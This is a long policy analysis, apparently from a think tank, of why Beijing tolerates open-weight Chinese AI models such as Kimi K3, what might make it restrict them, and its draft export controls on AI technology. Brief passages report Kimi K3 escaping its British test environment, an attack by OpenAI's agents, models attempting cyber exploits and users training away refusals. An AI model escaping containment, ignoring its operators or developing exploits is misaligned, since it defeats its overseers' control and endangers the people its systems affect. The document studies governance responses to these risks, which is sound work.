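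Offline use appeals to Chinese officials for national security reasons. A ministry, bank or military unit with its own copy of a model can run it on machines with no internet connection and train it further on confidential data. The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, whom Cheung and Wang discuss, argue that a foreign closed model sends data abroad, is hard to inspect and can become unavailable at any time. A Chinese closed model solves the first two problems, but its owner could still cut off service. On 12 June, Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 because of an order they had no part in.

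Civilian agencies do use models this way. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that at least 72 local government agencies had built localised versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems by March 2025. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk found CAC guidance from October 2025 that forbids officials to put state secrets into AI models not cleared to handle them, which implies that some models are cleared. Cheung and Wang explain why such models appeal to military users but give no example of a unit that runs a particular model.

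The security argument is a reason for Chinese users to have the weights, but not for anyone else to have them. DeepSeek could give the army a copy privately, but publication spares thousands of smaller users, such as county governments and regional banks, from having to negotiate for one. Beijing could keep most of this benefit by allowing downloads only inside China.

### From free models to Chinese standards

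Diplomacy, by contrast, requires that foreigners be able to get the models. In his speech, Xi announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier, had been set up in Shanghai. It has 29 founding members, including Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and Russia. Its stated aim is to help developing countries obtain and use AI, and Chatham House also sees it as a way for Beijing to lead the drafting of international rules. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

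Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up more than a decade ago to offer development finance before its rivals proposed an alternative. Loans take years to arrange, but many of the countries WAICO is meant to attract already have the open-weight models. Zhang Huibin describes the aim as "using technology to carry rules". He expects governments that adopt a Chinese model to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it, and thinks this is more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

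Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, explains how that might happen. A ministry picks a Chinese model because it is free. Its engineers learn the model's tools and build their own versions on top. The ministry then buys the cloud service or chips that run these versions best, and it returns to the same laboratory for the next release because switching would waste this work. She sees this as a repeat of how Huawei's cheap network equipment made many countries dependent on Chinese suppliers. In 2025 Malaysia launched a "sovereign AI" that ran a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under US pressure.

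Sharma acknowledges that this dependence is still shallow, because a ministry could move to a US model within months and the leading regional models in South-East Asia deliberately combine American and Chinese ones. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face from August 2024 to August 2025, and US developers for 15.8 percent. Nobody knows how many of those downloads led to a working product, so the figures support only modest conclusions.

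K3 itself is poorly suited to poor countries because it is expensive to run. It needs roughly a dozen advanced chips and a couple of million dollars, according to an estimate Zakaria cites. Renting it was not especially cheap at first either. Most of the seven hosts charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $15 per million output tokens, which is less than the leading US models cost but more than earlier Chinese ones. The small versions of Alibaba's Qwen, some of which fit on a phone, are probably doing more for Beijing in the developing world. Schaefer is also sceptical about WAICO, because China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been very successful. She wants to see a wider range of countries join.

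### Why some companies publish and others don't

The state has encouraged open-source technology since 2017, but it seems to have done little to make particular companies publish their weights. Meinhardt and colleagues find that it has mostly created good conditions through education, research funding and computing infrastructure. DeepSeek appears to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous. In an unconfirmed transcript of the investor meeting, translated by The Low Down (2026), Liang says that "the government won't give me a single cent". He was presumably trying to show investors that DeepSeek would have to support itself, but a national AI investment fund did join that round.

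Moonshot publishes its models because it needs attention. According to the newsletter Interconnected, its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones. Moonshot also needs other companies' machines to run its models, and the licence for K3 gives it a way to charge those companies. Anyone may run and modify K3 for free, but a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must first sign a separate agreement. Interconnected notes that almost every cloud platform in this business is above that threshold, and expects Moonshot to take a share of the revenue. Revenue from Moonshot's own paid service has reportedly tripled since K3's release.

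The new licence also has a political drawback. Before K3, a US host could download a Chinese model and sell access to it without an agreement with the developer, and it was unclear whether the courts would let Washington prohibit that. Interconnected argues that US sanctions and rules on foreign transactions would apply more clearly to a contract with Moonshot, because the host is then doing business with a Chinese company.

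Z.ai, another Beijing developer without a large cloud business, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its strategy after seeing how much attention DeepSeek's R1 received. Li Zixuan, its director of product, told ChinaTalk that a company has to "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it". He also said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the US market, because Americans won't send their data to its servers. They can run a published model on their own servers.

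Alibaba and ByteDance need less outside help. Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, so it can serve many users itself, and it profits when a model brings them to its data centres. It has published most of the Qwen family but kept the strongest versions of Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.6 for paying customers. In January 2026 Chinese media reported a dispute between Alibaba engineers, who wanted to release the weights in full, and managers, who cared more about revenue from paid access. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing its top model and copied Moonshot's idea of charging outside hosts. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed.

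All four companies operate under the same government and heard the same official praise of open source, so state policy cannot explain why they chose differently. Differences in their access to computing power and customers explain it better. Alibaba's reversals show how quickly these business decisions can change. If Moonshot gets enough chips to serve everyone who wants Kimi, it may keep a model closed without any official asking it to.

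### Does permission mean approval?

Webster infers from the releases that officials did not consider these models an unacceptable risk. The inference is sound if officials knew what K3 could do, had time to act and could agree on a decision, but each of these conditions is open to doubt.

Officials would not have learned about K3's most dangerous abilities from the filing tests, which mostly concern content. Zakaria thinks Beijing would learn that a model was unusually dangerous only if the developer said so and officials believed it. Lily Ottinger, also of ChinaTalk, doubts that developers would volunteer the information. The Chinese researchers she has met expect to make their models as safe as the law requires and no safer. Irene Zhang disagrees and thinks the CAC is in close contact with the laboratories and must have some idea of what is coming. But an informal warning that a model is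 powerful is much less useful than a measurement of which systems it can break into.

Officials had at least eleven days to act between the model's launch on Moonshot's platform and the publication of its weights. Webster is surely right that a phone call in that time would have been enough to stop publication. But eleven days is short for a proper examination by an agency that has never done one, and the US voluntary review allows up to 30. Ottinger suggests that Moonshot's delay may have been a sign of caution, but for those eleven days it also made the company the only seller of a model in great demand.

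Agreement between agencies is the most doubtful of the three. Earlier in July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. The reports do not mention Moonshot. So at least one ministry was already worried, though perhaps more about foreigners acquiring Chinese technology than about cyberattacks. While a government is still arguing about a rule, a release goes ahead unless a senior enough official stops it.

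Webster's case is stronger because K3 was one of several such releases. DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2 came out before it, and more Chinese open-weight models followed. Officials might overlook one model, but they are unlikely to have overlooked a series that made front pages abroad. They also had reason not to worry. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computing power to use such large models in a way that threatens China, and that the United States, which has that power, already has better models.

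The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that nobody with the power to stop K3's release was alarmed enough to do so, on the limited information officials probably had. It does not establish that the model was safe. Webster warns that asking why Beijing has not barred open releases assumes there was some reason to expect it to. In July 2026, it was normal for officials to let a company publish its model, and doing so did not require them to decide anything about the next model.

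## What would make Beijing stop or restrict a model?

Webster suggests that Chinese officials will probably curb open models only when they see security risks that outweigh the commercial and reputational benefits of openness and that they cannot reduce by other means. Under this rule, an alarming test result would not be enough if officials believed that the developer could retrain the model, filter its answers or limit who uses it.

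The rule is sensible but hard to prove wrong. If Beijing lets a model out, officials must have found the risk tolerable, and if Beijing blocks one, they must not have. The rule becomes useful only when someone says beforehand which events would tip the balance and what officials would do about them. They could respond in at least five ways, from mild to severe:

- require targeted mitigations, such as removing dangerous material from the training data;
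- make developers test for a dangerous ability before release;
- let a company sell access to a model but forbid it to publish the weights;
- confine the model to users in China;
- issue a stop order against a model already on offer.

Beijing's decision also depends on who weighs the benefits and harms. Jordan Schneider argued on ChinaTalk that the Chinese state's benefits from open release are diffuse, such as good publicity and trouble for US companies, while the harms fall on a security apparatus that does not want to share hacking tools with everyone. Agencies with a concentrated interest often win arguments inside a government, so Beijing may restrict a model sooner than it would if it weighed the benefits and harms neutrally.

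### Seven events that could tip the balance

No Chinese law specifies which agency would respond to each of these events. The agencies and responses in the table are inferences from what each body already does.

| Trigger | What officials would have to see | Who would probably act | Response that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by dissidents | A campaign or leak that existing surveillance failed to stop | CAC and the Ministry of State Security | Tighter control of users and services in China |
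| Cyberattack on Chinese systems | Serious damage that older tools could not have done | CAC, industry ministry and Ministry of State Security | Compulsory cyber tests, and withheld weights for models that fail |
| Biological or chemical danger | A demonstration that a model gives real help | CAC, probably with the science ministry | Filtered training data and compulsory tests, then withheld weights |
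| Loss of control | Real damage by a model that ignored its operators | CAC and industry ministry | Rules for internal testing, and withheld weights for the most advanced models |
| Harm abroad | A credible public accusation against a Chinese model | Top leadership, through the commerce ministry | Withheld weights for the next model |
| Job losses or unrest | Layoffs that lead to protests | State Council | Limits on employers, not on models |
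| Loss of a strategic asset | Technology that foreigners could buy or copy | Commerce ministry and NDRC | Domestic use only |

Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to close open models because dissidents might use them, though foreign observers often expect it to. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to pass several identity checks on platforms that the state watches, so the authorities could probably trace the effort whether or not it used AI. Chinese developers also train some political discipline into their models before release, and few dissidents could afford the hardware to run the best ones. If discontent became too widespread for the police to contain, the party would be in danger with or without AI.

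This argument works better for protests than for leaks. Schneider said on ChinaTalk that China has not really had its own WikiLeaks, and that enough people with a few million dollars have strong feelings about its government. A group of exiles could use a powerful model to steal embarrassing files and publish them abroad without organising anyone inside China. He also said that officials thought differently about the public's access to foreign news after the New York Times reported in 2012 on money and elite politicians. That precedent suggests officials would first try to suppress the leaked files, and would restrict a model only if investigators tied the theft to it.

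An attack on Chinese computer systems is a more plausible trigger. Webster thinks it is entirely possible but would require several conditions at once. China already sees itself as very vulnerable to US sabotage and espionage, so a better hacking model changes the form of that vulnerability more than its extent. Attackers would also need the skill and computing power to use the model. Anthropic had skilled security experts and a great deal of computing power when it used Mythos to find security flaws. Beijing therefore has to judge whether any attackers already have the motive, skills and computing power, and lack only a better open model.

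Some groups would probably use AI to hack Chinese targets. ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang mentions the scammers in Myanmar who want Chinese citizens' personal data, and her colleague Aqib Zakaria notes that China's state-owned companies have notoriously poor cybersecurity. Lily Ottinger suggests that officials might still be calm, because the government has systematically acquired zero-day vulnerabilities for years and is used to having plenty of them. Fear of a backlash has often kept China from using them, she adds, but a criminal gang has much less to lose.

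In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report. No Chinese order against DeepSeek has become public since. Officials would presumably need to see a more serious incident inside China before restricting a model, such as an attack that shut down a power company and that hackers could not have carried out with older tools. Even then, they might struggle to prove which model the attackers had used, because a developer has no record of the prompts when someone runs a downloaded copy on private machines.

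Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, thinks removing material on cyber offence from the training data strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though he says no current method eliminates the risk. Mitigations of this kind, which Webster has in mind, make a ban on publishing weights less likely as long as officials believe they work. But cyber danger is now an official ground for control. When the Ministry of Commerce proposed its export controls in October, a spokesperson cited AI that generates and modifies malicious code by itself, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

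A biological or chemical danger would be more serious than a cyber one, because a vaccine takes far longer to make than a software patch. Webster thinks that a proof of concept, preferably in a laboratory, could get leaders' attention. To justify a restriction, it would have to show that the model gave help people could not easily get elsewhere. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' biological abilities would soon be enough to do harm.

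Some Chinese scholars want to decide in advance which models to restrict. Huang Li, whose work Cheung and Wang describe, proposes a negative list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose parameters could help find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the wording on computer flaws would cover almost every good coding model, so Beijing would have to give up most of its open releases to adopt it.

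Webster expects milder measures. Developers can keep key information out of the training data or train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and officials may decide that this is enough for China. But users of an open model can train away its refusals. Well-informed officials would therefore ask for filtered data and a test of what the model can do, and would block the release of the weights if the model failed the test.

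Official Chinese guidance has addressed loss of control for some time. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework prescribed circuit breakers under human authority, according to Hogue-Spears. But neither the July attack by OpenAI's agents nor Kimi K3's escape from its British test environment has led to a known Chinese restriction. Officials would probably act only after a model ignored its operators and caused real damage, and they would be more likely to act if the model were Chinese or running in China.

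Withholding weights would not address such an incident well if it happened during a developer's own tests, before any release. Rules on how companies isolate the models they are testing would be a more direct response, but the current filing system does not cover internal use. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Webster cites, suggests that a major incident could still lead officials to stop the most advanced open releases without stopping all the others.

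In Webster's calculation, harm abroad would both add a risk and damage the reputation that makes openness attractive. He compares the possible reaction to the recriminations against China over Covid. Ottinger imagines a cyberattack shutting down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor in a partner country such as Pakistan, which has some of these reactors. If the attackers had used a Chinese model, Beijing would have supplied both the reactor and the means of attacking it. Officials would find it much harder to ignore a friendly government with evidence than a vague suspicion. They would also have an incentive to take the risk of a release. Zakaria thinks that releasing a Mythos-class model without a major incident would be excellent publicity for China, because many users dislike the safeguards on Fable 5.

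Job losses could anger ordinary people more than any of this. Irene Zhang says that the Chinese public's negative feelings about AI mostly concern jobs and the economy, and that warnings of catastrophe have not caught on. But withholding a model's weights would not bring the jobs back, because employers could still pay for access to the model. Officials worried about unrest would do more to prevent it by limiting dismissals or subsidising new jobs. Mass layoffs could therefore plausibly lead Beijing to intervene in how companies use AI, but would give it little reason to stop a particular model.

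Beijing has already acted to keep valuable technology at home. In April, the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents. It did so even though Manus had moved from China to Singapore before the sale, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) described the intervention as an attempt to keep AI innovations in China.

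The commerce ministry applied similar thinking when it met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July. The meetings covered unreleased models as well as published ones, and officials raised the idea of making the leakage or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, interpreted the discussions as a sign of growing worry about hacking (*Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector*, 2026). Officials may have had both motives, but a law against leaks would protect a harmless and valuable model as much as a dangerous one.

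Webster's rule does not fit this motive well. It is based on weighing the risks of publication against the benefits, but a government may want to keep a model to itself even when the risk of misuse is small. This is the easiest of the seven triggers to set off, because officials would only have to conclude that foreigners were gaining more from the model than China was. They would not need an attack, a laboratory demonstration or any test of dangerous abilities.

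### Will the danger appear in America first?

Webster offers another reason for Beijing's patience. People in Silicon Valley generally put the leading open Chinese models about six months behind the leading US ones, so if greater ability brings new dangers, those dangers should appear in a US model first. Several Chinese experts have told Webster they expect Americans to be the first to encounter loss of control or other unintended behaviour. Officials in Beijing could then block the next Chinese release, or allow it but require whatever remedy had worked in the United States.

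Mythos is an example of how this could work. Anthropic described the model in April 2026, and in June Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie predicted that China would have an equivalent before the end of the year. Even if he was right, Beijing had about eight months' warning. During that time, one of the industry ministry's research centres began work on its benchmark, TC260 rewrote its risk framework, and the commerce ministry drafted export controls.

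US restrictions may give Chinese regulators more time to prepare than Tang expected. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but may not launch it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027 if the company loses its overseas computing power. The causes include new US chip rules and better US defences against distillation.

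But being six months behind protects China much less from dangers that take time to emerge than from those people notice quickly. Suppose a US company releases a model in January, and a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equivalent in July. If researchers discover a serious danger in February, Beijing has five months to act. If criminals take until September to work out how to exploit the US model, the Chinese weights will have been public for two months. Washington could still have the US model switched off, as it did with Fable 5, but Beijing could not recall the published Chinese weights.

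Beijing might also not hear about the danger, because US developers keep some models private and the US government keeps the results of its reviews secret. Even a public warning about a US model would not show whether a particular Chinese model had the same ability. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) warns that without reliable ways of measuring dangerous capabilities, officials may misjudge some models. An open model that they approve by mistake would then spread around the world.

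The fast-follower argument fails if the danger is specific to one Chinese model, which is possible because developers use different data, designs and safeguards. If contaminated training data taught a Chinese coding agent to leak passwords, officials could not learn of it from American experience. The US–UK government analysis that Webster cites found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits, which officials could not have learned by studying Claude. Users who retrain a published model can also create dangers that officials would never discover from a closed US model.

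Someone in China would have to test the Chinese model to find such a danger. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), developers there generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, so they are unlikely to run such tests unprompted.

Being behind the United States could also make Chinese officials more willing to take risks. Ottinger thinks Beijing would be more likely to allow an open release if US companies were already two or three generations past Mythos, because comparable capabilities would already be available. Irene Zhang thinks this depends on whether the United States gains real economic or military advantages from its lead. If it does not, Beijing may feel it has time to consider alternatives. A longer lag would give Chinese officials more time to react to a danger, but it might also make them less inclined to act.

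### Three imagined launches

In July 2026, four ChinaTalk writers wrote three stories about the Chinese company Z.ai releasing an invented Mythos-class model called GLM 6. The stories are thought experiments, not evidence of Beijing's plans, but they help identify the decisions the outcome would depend on.

In the open-release story, Z.ai publishes GLM 6's weights a few hours after announcing the model. Security specialists soon discover that it can find zero-day vulnerabilities, as Mythos did. Chinese companies suffer more than American ones, which have already used Mythos to strengthen their systems. But GLM 6 is also a huge commercial success, so officials are torn and do not restrict it. They later quietly introduce a stricter licensing regime that tests new models for cyber capabilities.

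In the scenario of restricted access for defenders, a senior leader implies in a speech that developers should share breakthrough models with ministries and large companies before releasing them. Z.ai proposes a Chinese version of Project Glasswing to the CAC. Ministries and state companies such as State Grid use the model to find flaws in their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security looks for flaws to exploit abroad. The public release then stalls because no official wants to take responsibility for it. Z.ai eventually sells access to a version with strong safeguards and keeps the full weights private.

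In the state-takeover story, the CAC requires companies to report every major update and to give the government exclusive access. Testers from the security ministry and the army recognise what GLM 6 can do. Two days after receiving the model, officials summon Z.ai's leaders. The state takes the full version for its own use, the company releases a weakened one, and Beijing begins hacking countries with poor defences.

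The writers gave these probabilities, in percent:

| Writer | Open release | Restricted access for defenders | State takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | 20 | 65 | 15 |
| Zakaria | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Ottinger | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| Irene Zhang | 30 | 25 | 45 |

The four forecasters gave restricted access the highest average probability, 45 percent, but they are colleagues who had discussed the question together, so their forecasts are not independent. Their reasons are more useful than their numbers. Zakaria considers a takeover unlikely because the government would first have to know how good the model was. Schneider thinks Xi learned from his earlier campaign against technology companies that the state cannot be relied on for breakthroughs.

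Irene Zhang bases her higher figure on China's history of secret strategic projects, including the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" nuclear and satellite programme. She argues that a government could hide a model more easily than mines and factories, because outsiders cannot tell from satellite images which chips a data centre contains or how heavily it uses them. The people would be harder to hide, because China has only a small circle of star AI researchers, many of whom have worked overseas, and colleagues would notice if several disappeared into a secret laboratory.

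Ottinger expects a Chinese version of Glasswing to cause infighting. Anthropic could share Mythos with Microsoft because Microsoft was not a serious rival in frontier models. In China, nearly every large technology company, even the delivery company Meituan, has its own model, so Z.ai would be giving its best work to its competitors. Officials could avoid much of the infighting by starting with ministries, banks and electricity companies. Hogue-Spears also expects access in stages, beginning with tests by government agencies and trusted institutions, then monitored online access with real-name registration and usage logs, and then a reduced version for consumers.

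Events since July resemble parts of the restricted-access story. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, the real Z.ai ran security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. In November Alibaba released its newest flagship without the weights. But as far as the public record shows, these were company decisions. Z.ai acted without the senior leader's speech that starts the process in the story.

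### Long tolerance, then a sudden campaign

China has repeatedly tolerated an industry for years and then acted against it within days. In late October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and of the financial technology company Ant Group, criticised China's financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai. Regulators soon halted Ant's stock-market listing, which would have been the world's largest, 48 hours before trading was due to begin. The ride-hailing company DiDi listed in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of DiDi, and soon ordered app stores to remove its app. Later that July, the central authorities barred companies from making a profit on tutoring in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry's business.

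The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang explains this pattern in her book *High Wire* (2024). She told Hendrix (*How China Regulates Tech*, 2024) that Chinese regulators tend to do either very little or too much because they answer to the top leadership, not to courts or voters. Regulators avoid confronting an industry while the leaders favour it or have not made their wishes clear. When the leaders signal alarm, agencies compete to show their loyalty and go too far.

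Zhang's earlier paper, *Agility Over Stability* (2021), explains why top leaders learn of problems so late. They have great power but little time or specialist knowledge, so they delegate to regulators. Companies lobby both the leaders and the regulators, and censorship mutes public complaints. By the time bad news reaches the top leaders, the problem may be a crisis. Zhang compares the result to "bang-bang control", an engineering term for a controller that switches abruptly between two states, like a heater that can only be fully on or off.

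The campaign of about 18 months that followed Ma's speech shows how much damage officials can do without a formal penalty. On Christmas Eve 2020, the competition regulator announced in a single sentence that it was investigating Alibaba. The company's shares fell more than 13 percent on the next trading day, cutting its market value by over $100 billion. Four months later the regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and the shares rose.

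Zhang thinks regulators had a real concern about Ant. It presented itself as a technology company to avoid the licences and requirements that apply to financial firms, though it was large enough to threaten the financial system if it got into trouble. Estimates put its value at about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan's. Ma's public challenge helped bring the concern to the leadership's attention.

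Applied to AI, her account explains how Beijing could allow Kimi K3 in July and block a similar model a few months later without changing the law. In his Shanghai speech, Xi asked for both openness and control. On her theory, regulators usually wait when they get a mixed message like that. A clear statement of alarm from a top leader would therefore be a better warning of a crackdown than anything in the published rules. The theory also suggests that the first serious intervention would go too far. If hackers used one Chinese model to shut down a railway, agencies eager to show their loyalty might stop every large open release.

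China has alternately loosened and tightened its AI policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes minimal regulation from 2017 to early 2020, a crackdown until late 2022, and then, until DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, a loosening to help the economy. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview in The Strategist, Zhang described this cycle as characteristic of Chinese regulation.

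The comparison with AI is imperfect because internet platforms grew for years before regulators intervened, whereas officials announced draft rules for chatbots soon after ChatGPT became popular. Some technology companies have persuaded officials to change such policies while they were still drafts, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). Regulators and AI developers therefore already know each other, and news of a problem should reach the leadership faster than it did with Ant. This applies mainly to problems with content. Officials who do not test models for hacking ability could know as little about it as the leadership once knew about Ant's finances.

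A crackdown on AI would also do Beijing more harm. Zhang thinks the campaign of 2020 to 2022 drove away investors, discouraged entrepreneurs and probably widened the gap between Chinese and US technology companies, because the AI boom was helping the US companies grow quickly. Beijing wants its AI developers to close that gap. Leaders who remember the last campaign have good reason to choose narrower measures, at least until something frightens them.

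Late action also worked in the earlier cases. Ant had not yet sold its shares when Beijing stopped its listing, tutoring companies had to stop or change what they sold, and the CAC could have DiDi's app removed from Chinese app stores days after the company listed. Beijing could block the release of a model's weights as late as it stopped Ant, by calling the developer two days before publication. Two days after publication, people in other countries would already have copies, so Beijing could not withdraw the weights as it did DiDi's app.

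## What would China's draft export controls on AI models restrict?

The draft would require companies to get a licence before moving China's most advanced AI technology abroad, and would ban the export of some tools for cyberattacks. Foreigners could still use Chinese models online, and developers could still publish model weights under a licence that officials would grant automatically. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have adopted or amended the draft, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October.

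### From private meetings to a public draft

The plan to restrict foreign access became public in July, when Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had been meeting for about a month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times' version of the story, says officials from the NDRC, the state planner, also attended. The participants discussed limits on both closed and open models, and on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Two of the sources said the scope was still undecided and any limits might apply only to future models.

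Two of the sources also said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Washington using Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests. That worry helps explain why officials had begun to treat a strong model as something a country should keep for itself, even though keeping Chinese models at home would not stop an American one from finding flaws in Chinese software.

Legal scholars had already proposed a possible system, now known as tiered governance, at a roundtable in May that an official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file them. More advanced technologies would face a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China. Huang Li's negative list of models whose weights nobody may publish would be one way to define the top tier.

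On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's export catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, in four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others concern biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list, and they need a licence to export those on its restricted list. The draft would prohibit six of the AI technologies and restrict the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

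The ministry presents this as routine, because it has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In 2020 it added algorithms after President Trump threatened to ban TikTok from the United States unless the company sold its American business. In July 2025 it added battery manufacturing technologies, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them. Frontier models are an unusual addition by that standard, because the best Chinese models still trail the best American ones.

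The ministry says the draft reflects "graded and classified" management, which sounds like the scholars' tiers. But the scholars wanted a security review for advanced technologies, and officials have little opportunity to conduct one when they grant a licence automatically.

The public could comment until 15 November. Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue changes as a draft on 17 November, as did Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer on 3 December.

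### Which large models would need a licence?

A large model could be covered because of the data its developer used, or because of its scale and standing.

The draft would ban the export of models used to provide services after being trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. Models trained on "important data" would need a licence. China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the rule can apply even if the data never leaves China, such as when a company trains a model on it in China and delivers only the weights to a foreign customer.

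The draft has two exceptions for important data. The first covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The second covers models whose training material contains no more than 0.1 percent important data, if the model does not reproduce that data or substantially improve research on core technologies in the field, and the developer takes security measures.

Separately, the draft would require a licence to export the core technology of any large model that meets at least one of these tests:

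- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a computer performs;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten.

Core technology includes a model's weights, important intermediate versions, source code, and design, as well as methods for training it or running it faster.

Sources disagree on whether a model must meet more than one of the draft's technical tests to be restricted. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, describes the restriction as covering models that were trained on important data *and* have at least 2 trillion parameters. If that were right, a huge model trained only on ordinary web pages would not be restricted for its size alone. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats important data as a separate ground for control, and ChinaTalk also finds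 that any one of the three technical tests is enough. Their reading is more reliable because it follows the draft's individual entries.

No released Chinese model had met the computing test by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. But four recent Chinese models meet the parameter test, with more than 2 trillion parameters each: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Chinese developers often save computing power by building large models that use only a small part of the network for each task, so a model can meet the parameter test without meeting the computing test. Many more models will probably meet the parameter test, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

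The ranking test is the vaguest. It refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any, and it covers rankings of overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, among other measures. A cheap model could need a licence because many people use it, and another model could need one because it ranked ninth for safety.

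None of these tests measures how dangerous a model is. A company would need a licence for a model with 2.1 trillion parameters that is good at translation but poor at hacking. Another company, whose model has 1.9 trillion parameters and is excellent at hacking but ranks eleventh, would need one only if one of the draft's entries on cyber tools covered the model.

### Attack tools and agents

The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology for carrying out cyberattacks and for generating and altering malicious code. The conditions refer to critical information infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Global Times reported that, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson, such tools could threaten China and "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors acquired them. Technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities would need only a licence, presumably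 because defenders use it too.

It is unclear whether the prohibition covers general-purpose models. A program built to write malware is an obvious target, but a frontier model that writes good software can often write malware too. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to look at a product's actual functions, intended use and the technical criteria rather than its name. The distinction matters a great deal for open-weight models because the automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies. If officials decided that a model was itself a prohibited attack tool, its developer could not apply for a licence.

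The draft would also prohibit exporting high-performing agents designed mainly for use inside sensitive systems, such as those of the military or central government. This rule seems intended to keep the state's own tools out of foreign hands, whether or not anyone could use them for an attack.

Agents for ordinary customers could still need a licence if they were capable enough. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the state-run-press magazine Nanfengchuang, lists some of the thresholds. An agent would be covered if it could break a job into at least 20 steps, with 80 percent accuracy in dividing the work and 90 percent success on the individual steps. It would also be covered if it could choose correctly among 200 outside tools at least 90 percent of the time and reliably combine three or more of them. These criteria come much closer to measuring what a system can do than a parameter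 count does, and they would apply whatever the agent is used for.

All these rules apply only to exports. They would not require a company to test an attack tool, nor would they stop it from selling one to a customer in mainland China, though other Chinese laws might.

### Three ways to take a model abroad

The ministry's main test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. If a developer in Hangzhou finished a model with 3 trillion parameters, trained without core or important data, and officials did not consider it an attack tool, the model would still be restricted because of its size. How the controls apply would then depend on how the developer offers it.

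The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it would not affect Kimi K3 or other models whose weights anyone can download. Releasing a new model's weights would qualify for an automatic licence. A commerce ministry spokesperson said such exports could basically go ahead as soon as the company reports them (Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026).

This is a light requirement, but it applies at the only point when Beijing could stop a model from spreading. Officials would learn of a release before the weights were public, and the developer would need them to grant a request, even if they normally did so at once. The draft does not explain when, if ever, they might refuse. Publication would lift the controls only on what the developer published, so unpublished training code and any private methods for running the model faster would remain controlled.

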